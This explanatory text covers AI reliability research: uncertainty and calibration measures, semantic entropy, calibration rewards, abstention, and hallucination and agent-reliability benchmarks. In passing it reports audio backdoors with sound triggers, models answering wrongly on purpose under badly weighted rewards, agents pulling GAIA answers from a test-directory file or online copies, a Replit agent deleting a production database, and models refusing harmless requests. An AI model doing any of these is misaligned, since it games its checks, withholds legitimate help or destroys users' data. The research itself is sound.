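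Audio models can also rely too much on language and too little on sound, as image models do in the banana example. Luo and colleagues describe training methods that shift a model's attention from textual shortcuts to the sound. Their survey also covers threats such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a particular sound, and the leakage of biometric information from a speaker's voice.

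Luo and colleagues judge research on attacks to be mature and defences to be limited and mostly reactive. This is an assessment of the literature, not a measured failure rate for any current product. Training a robust audio encoder would also require specifying which small changes the model should ignore. FARE largely avoided this choice because changing a picture by a few brightness levels rarely alters what it shows, whereas a slight change of intonation can turn a statement into a question.

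## Experiments on detecting and preventing false answers

Most of a model's false answers involve no attacker or misleading picture. A model could avoid many of them by abstaining, but only if some signal distinguishes its likely errors from its other answers. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' outputs and activations, and have trained models to act on it.

### Ways to extract uncertainty

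Token probabilities are the cheapest measure, because the model computes them anyway. For an answer of T tokens, a common score is the average log-probability:

(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A low token probability may mean that the model is unsure of a fact, or only that the fact can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability of one answer, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls token-level measures unreliable. By contrast, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that a reasoning model typically settles on an answer in its chain of thought, which inflates the probabilities of the final answer's tokens.

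A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, though models tend to overstate it. A related method, P(True), shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. If the two replies have logits ℓ_True and ℓ_False, the confidence is

σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A difference of 2 gives 88%. Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. A probe can also learn to predict errors from the model's activations, but it needs answers already marked right or wrong, and outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

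### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|, summed over bins B

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

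Brier = (1/N) · Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A outputs a confidence of 60% for every answer. Model B outputs 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right.

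| | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence gives no reason to check one answer before another. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they trained a linear probe to predict a reasoning model's errors on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The probe's ECE was a respectable 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55. The probabilities of the answer tokens had a much worse ECE of 0.36 but a better AUROC of 0.72.

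The second kind of fault is easier to repair. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) rescaled P(True) scores from Qwen3-14B, an open model, using 500 questions with known answers. The new confidence is σ(αz + β), where z is the difference between the two logits, and α and β are chosen to fit those answers. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, but AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the rescaling left the answers in the same order. Improving discrimination requires a more informative score.

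### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to one question agree in meaning, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened. Another model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each follows from the other. Both directions matter because "it opened in 1912" follows from "it opened in May 1912" but not the reverse. In this example, seven answers give 1912 in various wordings, two give 1913 and one gives 1921.

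The third step computes the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the samples as its probability:

−Σ P(c) · ln P(c) = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The system flags an answer if the entropy exceeds a threshold. For long texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to one claim at a time by checking whether each of 25 new samples supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

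Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of it in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the test showed that the method detects confabulations and works on questions it was not tuned for. Confabulations are hallucinations in which the false answer is arbitrary, so it tends to change from one sample to the next.

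A model can also give the same false answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They measured how well different methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models and two question sets.

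| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy could hardly have detected the self-consistent errors, because answers that all have the same meaning have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, and many right answers vary more than that. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that vary but about as many self-consistent ones,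 or slightly more, so the errors that semantic entropy misses make up a larger share of those models' errors. Reinforcement learning may add to them, since *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that training on average reward can concentrate a model's probability on single outputs.

The method in the last row of the table works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the gain comes from using a more capable model as the checker. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activations. A small model from another family still helped a little, raising AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

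Results also depend heavily on the questions. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.595 on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), where a detector combining it with 30 other features reached 0.825 in its best run. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average, and other researchers have trained probes to estimate semantic entropy without the extra samples.

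### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model states a probability q that its answer is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. When the true probability is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

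If the weight of the penalty is doubled, the expected reward at q = p becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that the Brier penalty is safe only up to the original weight, and showed that models learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose under rewards that allow it.

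They also proved that safe rewards of this kind are closely related to the scoring rule with a stated threshold t from Kalai and colleagues. A confidence of c amounts to answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging that rule over all thresholds with weight 2(1 − t) gives

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Other weights make overconfidence more costly than underconfidence, which might suit a hospital.

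Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
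| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty made confidence far more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar questions, where confidence and accuracy typically differed by about 21 percentage points (an ECE of 0.21). *RL-ARC* (October 2026), a follow-up, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

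### Learning to abstain or choosing which answers to show

Developers can train a model to decide for itself whether to answer. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that express uncertainty about questions that seem beyond its knowledge, and TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate selector to decide whether to show each answer.

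Terven and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-14B in October 2026. They scored answers with a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule. At threshold τ, a right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the model, three times each. For the selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 marked answers, then rescaled its confidence on separate questions. The baseline was the original model's rescaled P(True) score. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. They tested transfer on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The results are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

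| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answered | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
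| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than the P(True) filter and made fewer mistakes. The extra answers came almost entirely from the stricter threshold, where the filter let through only two answers out of 2,000. At the 0.65 threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than a system that never answers.

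Reinforcement learning made the model abstain far more often, but the differences between the four versions were too erratic to show which design was best. One likely obstacle is that the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same question. If every response attempts an answer, raising τ lowers all the rewards by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. The model therefore learns about the penalty for errors only from questions on which it sometimes abstains.

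The comparison doesn't show which strategy is better in general, because the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning runs used 504. The grading also required an exact match with a listed answer, and a review of 150 responses found 40 that had been wrongly marked as errors. The selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after these corrections.

### Grounding answers in documents

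Retrieval gives the model facts it may never have learned. A search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Users can then check the answer against the passages. But retrieval also adds a new kind of error, in which the answer contradicts its source, and an answer that matches its source can still be false if the source is outdated.

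If the search finds the right passage with probability r, and the model errs at rate e₁ with the passage and e₂ without it, then

P(wrong answer) = r · e₁ + (1 − r) · e₂

With r = 0.9, e₁ = 2% and e₂ = 30%, the total error rate is 4.8%, and 3 of those 4.8 percentage points come from the one search in ten that fails. A better search engine would help, as would a model that could detect when its documents don't contain the answer.

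### How models commit to an answer

Many models fail to abstain even when their activations carry information that the question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues investigated why in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026). They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that did not contain the answer.

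Before the model writes anything, Nguyen and colleagues compare its strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain:

Δ = (highest logit of a token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention)

A Δ of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched what the model wrote in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, the share of unanswerable questions for which Δ was still zero or more ranged from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma.

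Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP sublayers, which process information at each token. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They repeated this with pressure to close every gate and with pressure to open every gate. They classed components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open as promoting abstention. Typically, about 5% of components qualified. Those promoting answers were concentrated in earlier layers, while those promoting abstention mostly acted later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering.

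Changing the components' strength provides causal evidence. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced the fabrication rate, the share of unanswerable questions that the models preferred to answer, from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. Even a thousandfold amplification of the abstention components didn't eliminate fabrication. The components' roles aren't fully distinct, though, because removing the answering components also made models more likely to answer and less able to tell answerable from unanswerable questions.

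A small network that takes the contributions of these components as input raised decision accuracy from 69.2% with Δ alone to 81.4%. Wrong refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, which is the 2.5-fold reduction the paper headlines. Fabrications fell much less, from 29.6% to about 25%, judging by the reported averages. Semantic entropy was nearly useless on this task, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60, while an existing detector that uses the full activations performed almost as well as the new method. These results don't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as a person's birthday that the model fails to recall.

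### Rates for current models

Wrong answers to answerable questions are what most published hallucination rates measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

so it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

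Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%. Its net score implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful errors are. Argon's rate was only 4%, but its absence from the top three net scores means that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In the September results for the test's first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, which a model can achieve by declining to answer nearly every question.

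Frontier models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the best net score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached a net score of 44 on the first version's 6,000 questions. However, newer releases don't always score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

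Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable, partly because they use different denominators. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The wrong answers make up 31% of the questions it attempted and 68% of those it didn't get right, and a developer could call any of these three figures the hallucination rate. Tests also differ in how hard their questions are and whether the model can search the web. Some measure a different ability, by giving the model a document to summarise and counting the claims that the document doesn't support. Scores can also change between versions of a test. For v1.1 of its test, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

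## Repeated runs and comparisons across many models

Most published hallucination rates come from one attempt at each question. They show how often a model is wrong overall, but not whether it would answer the same question correctly again, or after a small change in wording. This consistency matters more for agents, because an action such as a mistaken refund can be hard to undo. To measure consistency, researchers have to run the same tasks repeatedly and vary the conditions.

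### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent. Two measures describe k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.8, then for k = 3, pass@k is 99.2% and pass^k is 51.2%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate three solutions and test each one. An airline whose agent handles the same request from three customers needs pass^k, because each customer gets only one attempt.

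Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs as C(c, k) / C(n, k). This is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Four successes in five runs give 4/10, or 40%, for k = 3. Using 4/5 as p in p^k would give 51.2%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

### The Princeton study

The most detailed study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026). They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. Their broad definition of reliability includes robustness to accidental changes, but they did not test attacks.

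| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use each type of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
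| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Squared distance between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
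| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, and the agent's answer must match the listed answer. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 that passed checking.

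Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the developer allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature (which controls the randomness of sampling) to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. In ordinary use, the temperature is often higher, so agents may be less consistent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Other runs changed date formats and field names or made tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

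If one run searches, opens a file and calculates, while another opens the file, searches and calculates, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the order scores 1/3. The resource score is e^(−r), where r is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean. If r is 0.5, the score is 0.61, which is what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got on GAIA.

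The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Its formula is

safety = 1 − P(violation) · (average severity of a violation)

On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, broke a rule in 64% of runs. The violations had an average severity of 0.7, which gives a score of 1 − 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.55. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its errors affect these scores.

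### Measuring consistency of outcomes

If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the outcome score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

The formula, 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)², divides the variance of the results, p̂(1 − p̂), by 0.25, the largest variance pass-or-fail results can have, and subtracts the ratio from 1. In five runs, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

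An earlier preprint miscalculated this measure. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula used an estimate of variance that was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, and divided it by the wrong maximum. Every task with mixed results then got a negative score, which the program raised to zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, corrects the formula.

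The corrected score describes the five runs well but flatters an erratic agent. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would have a long-run score of 0, but over five runs it would average

(2/32) · 1 + (10/32) · 0.36 + (20/32) · 0.04 = 0.20

because five coin tosses sometimes all agree. Scores also say nothing about whether the steady outcome is success. Claude 3 Haiku got only 12.9% of GAIA runs right, yet its outcome consistency was 0.84, well above GPT-5.5's 0.60, because it failed most tasks every time.

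GPT-5.5 is still quite inconsistent. A task with both successes and failures scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.60 over five runs means that between 42% and 63% of the tasks had mixed results. Seeing GPT-5.5 complete one of those tasks gives little reason to expect it to succeed next time.

### Findings over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. One possible reason is that τ-bench allows only a limited set of actions, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

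The table compares Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. It combines scores from Princeton's *Benchmark*, which covers GAIA, with each model's scores from Princeton's *Agent* and *Claude 3 Haiku*.

| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
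| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Haiku was a small model even in 2024, so the comparison overstates progress at the frontier. Most of the gain in the overall score comes from predictability.

Newer models were better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and it got worse in some recent models. Even on τ-bench, letting agents skip the tasks they were least confident about usually raised accuracy no more than skipping tasks at random, with modest exceptions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A company therefore couldn't use most of these agents' confidence to decide which cases a person should check.

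The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Serious violations were rare, but a single one could be very damaging, as when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database.

Agents tended to take similar types of action in each run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can attempt a task in more ways. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, but they improved less in reliability than in accuracy.

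Agents varied widely in their sensitivity to wording. The robustness score divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Averaged over both benchmarks, the score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent succeeded about a quarter less often when the same request was phrased more casually.

Agents appeared to cope much better with tool failures, with most scores close to 1, but this may be because few failures reached them. The testing program made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%, then retried it up to three times, with recovery probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so by the published code only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

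The benchmarks also had faults. Rabanser and colleagues found two ways agents could get GAIA's answers, from a file in the test directory or from copies online, and blocked both before the final runs. Using only the checked τ-bench tasks raised accuracy and calibration, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. But only 26 tasks were left, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points, and running the same tasks more times can't remove the uncertainty from having so few.

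### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time. Some people therefore argue that developers only need to raise accuracy to make models reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. An owner can assign the failed tasks to people only if they stay the same from run to run.

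It is possible to calculate how close to perfect an agent must be before accuracy guarantees consistency. If its average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than

(2a − 1)²

This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with high enough accuracy must therefore be consistent, but agents at today's accuracy levels can still vary widely in consistency.

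Agents with similar accuracy can differ in consistency and robustness. Two agents in Princeton's combined table have accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8%. The first has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and the second 0.73, but the first keeps 96% of its accuracy on paraphrased instructions and the second only 76%.

However, the objection applies more strongly to the overall score. Across the 15 agents in that table, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability. Its correlation with the separate dimensions is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The Brier measure depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If an agent always states 100% confidence, its squared error is 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so its score equals its accuracy. Overconfident agents come close to this case, so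 their predictability rises when they get more tasks right, even if they get no better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

The apparent size of the reliability gains also depends on the scale. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the average failure rate on the two benchmarks fell by about two thirds, from 83% to 29%. The distance between the overall reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Reliability still improved more slowly, but the difference is smaller than a chart of the raw scores suggests, because the reliability score started much closer to its maximum.

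In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge some of these uncertainties. They note that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they estimate that the predictability of failures would matter until accuracy reached between 99.9% and 99.999%. They don't think current agents are on course to reach that level.

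Consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for generating story ideas would be useless if it gave the same idea every time. Programmers can tolerate an inconsistent coding assistant as long as they review its work before using it, but when an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures how success changes with the length of a task. It has skilled people complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then runs each agent six times on every task. For each agent it fits a curve of roughly the form

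P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

On METR's original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A simple model of failure shows how large this gap is. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, like a machine that breaks down at random. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), and the two horizons have a fixed ratio:

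80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value. The table shows the same comparison for other models. The horizons for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 are METR's figures, as reported on a forum in *tdko's shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
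|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 32 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min |

The gap means task length poorly predicts which tasks Opus 4.5 will fail. It fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones than it would at a constant failure rate. It finishes 289-minute tasks about half the time. If such a task were a chain of independent 27-minute tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, it would finish about 9% of the time.

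According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were therefore not entirely random. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency across all these tasks would be at least 0.67. Some short tasks may also need a skill that the model lacks. A company could identify those by testing in advance, but not by their length.

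The size of the gap is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the original 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. At 110 minutes, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the 27 minutes METR measured. A few unusual tasks could therefore account for much of the gap.

Many uses need far more than 80% success, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For Opus 4.5, extending the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while the constant-rate model gives four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and the 36-fold difference between them shows that very high reliability can't be estimated well from the 50% and 80% horizons.

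METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks. In January 2026 it put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes. A later correction to the fitting method changed its estimates again. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. In January the set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

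METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher reliability. The four models in the table are a partial exception. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. This comparison covers less than a year and depends heavily on the uncertain figure for Opus 4.5.

### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

Researchers compared models across many aspects of trustworthiness before agents became common. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with hostile prompts, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

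*TrustLLM* (2024), by Sun, Huang and colleagues, evaluated 16 models on more than 30 datasets covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. More useful models tended to be more trustworthy, and proprietary models generally did better than open ones, though some of the Llama 2 models came close. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests.

The models in both comparisons are long out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest. But the link between usefulness and trustworthiness also appeared in the more recent MultiTrust-X results for multimodal models. This link makes it hard to know whether a higher trust score reflects work on trustworthiness or only a more capable model.

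### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of dozens of models, tests how many safety benchmarks have this problem. The term means presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

The analysis first combines each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varies most across models. It then calculates the rank correlation between that score and the scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always score as safer, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that more capable models always score as less safe.

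Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general capability and training compute. These included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tests of how well answers match people's preferences. The Brier score also tracked capability closely, as expected, because it equals accuracy for an overconfident model. Calibration error and sycophancy correlated much less with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons.

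*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general gains in capability. This is a sensible rule for deciding which research to fund, because money spent on raising a benchmark score may add little if the score will rise anyway as models grow. Resistance to jailbreaks is a better target by this standard, since it depended little on capability in the AI Security Institute's tests.

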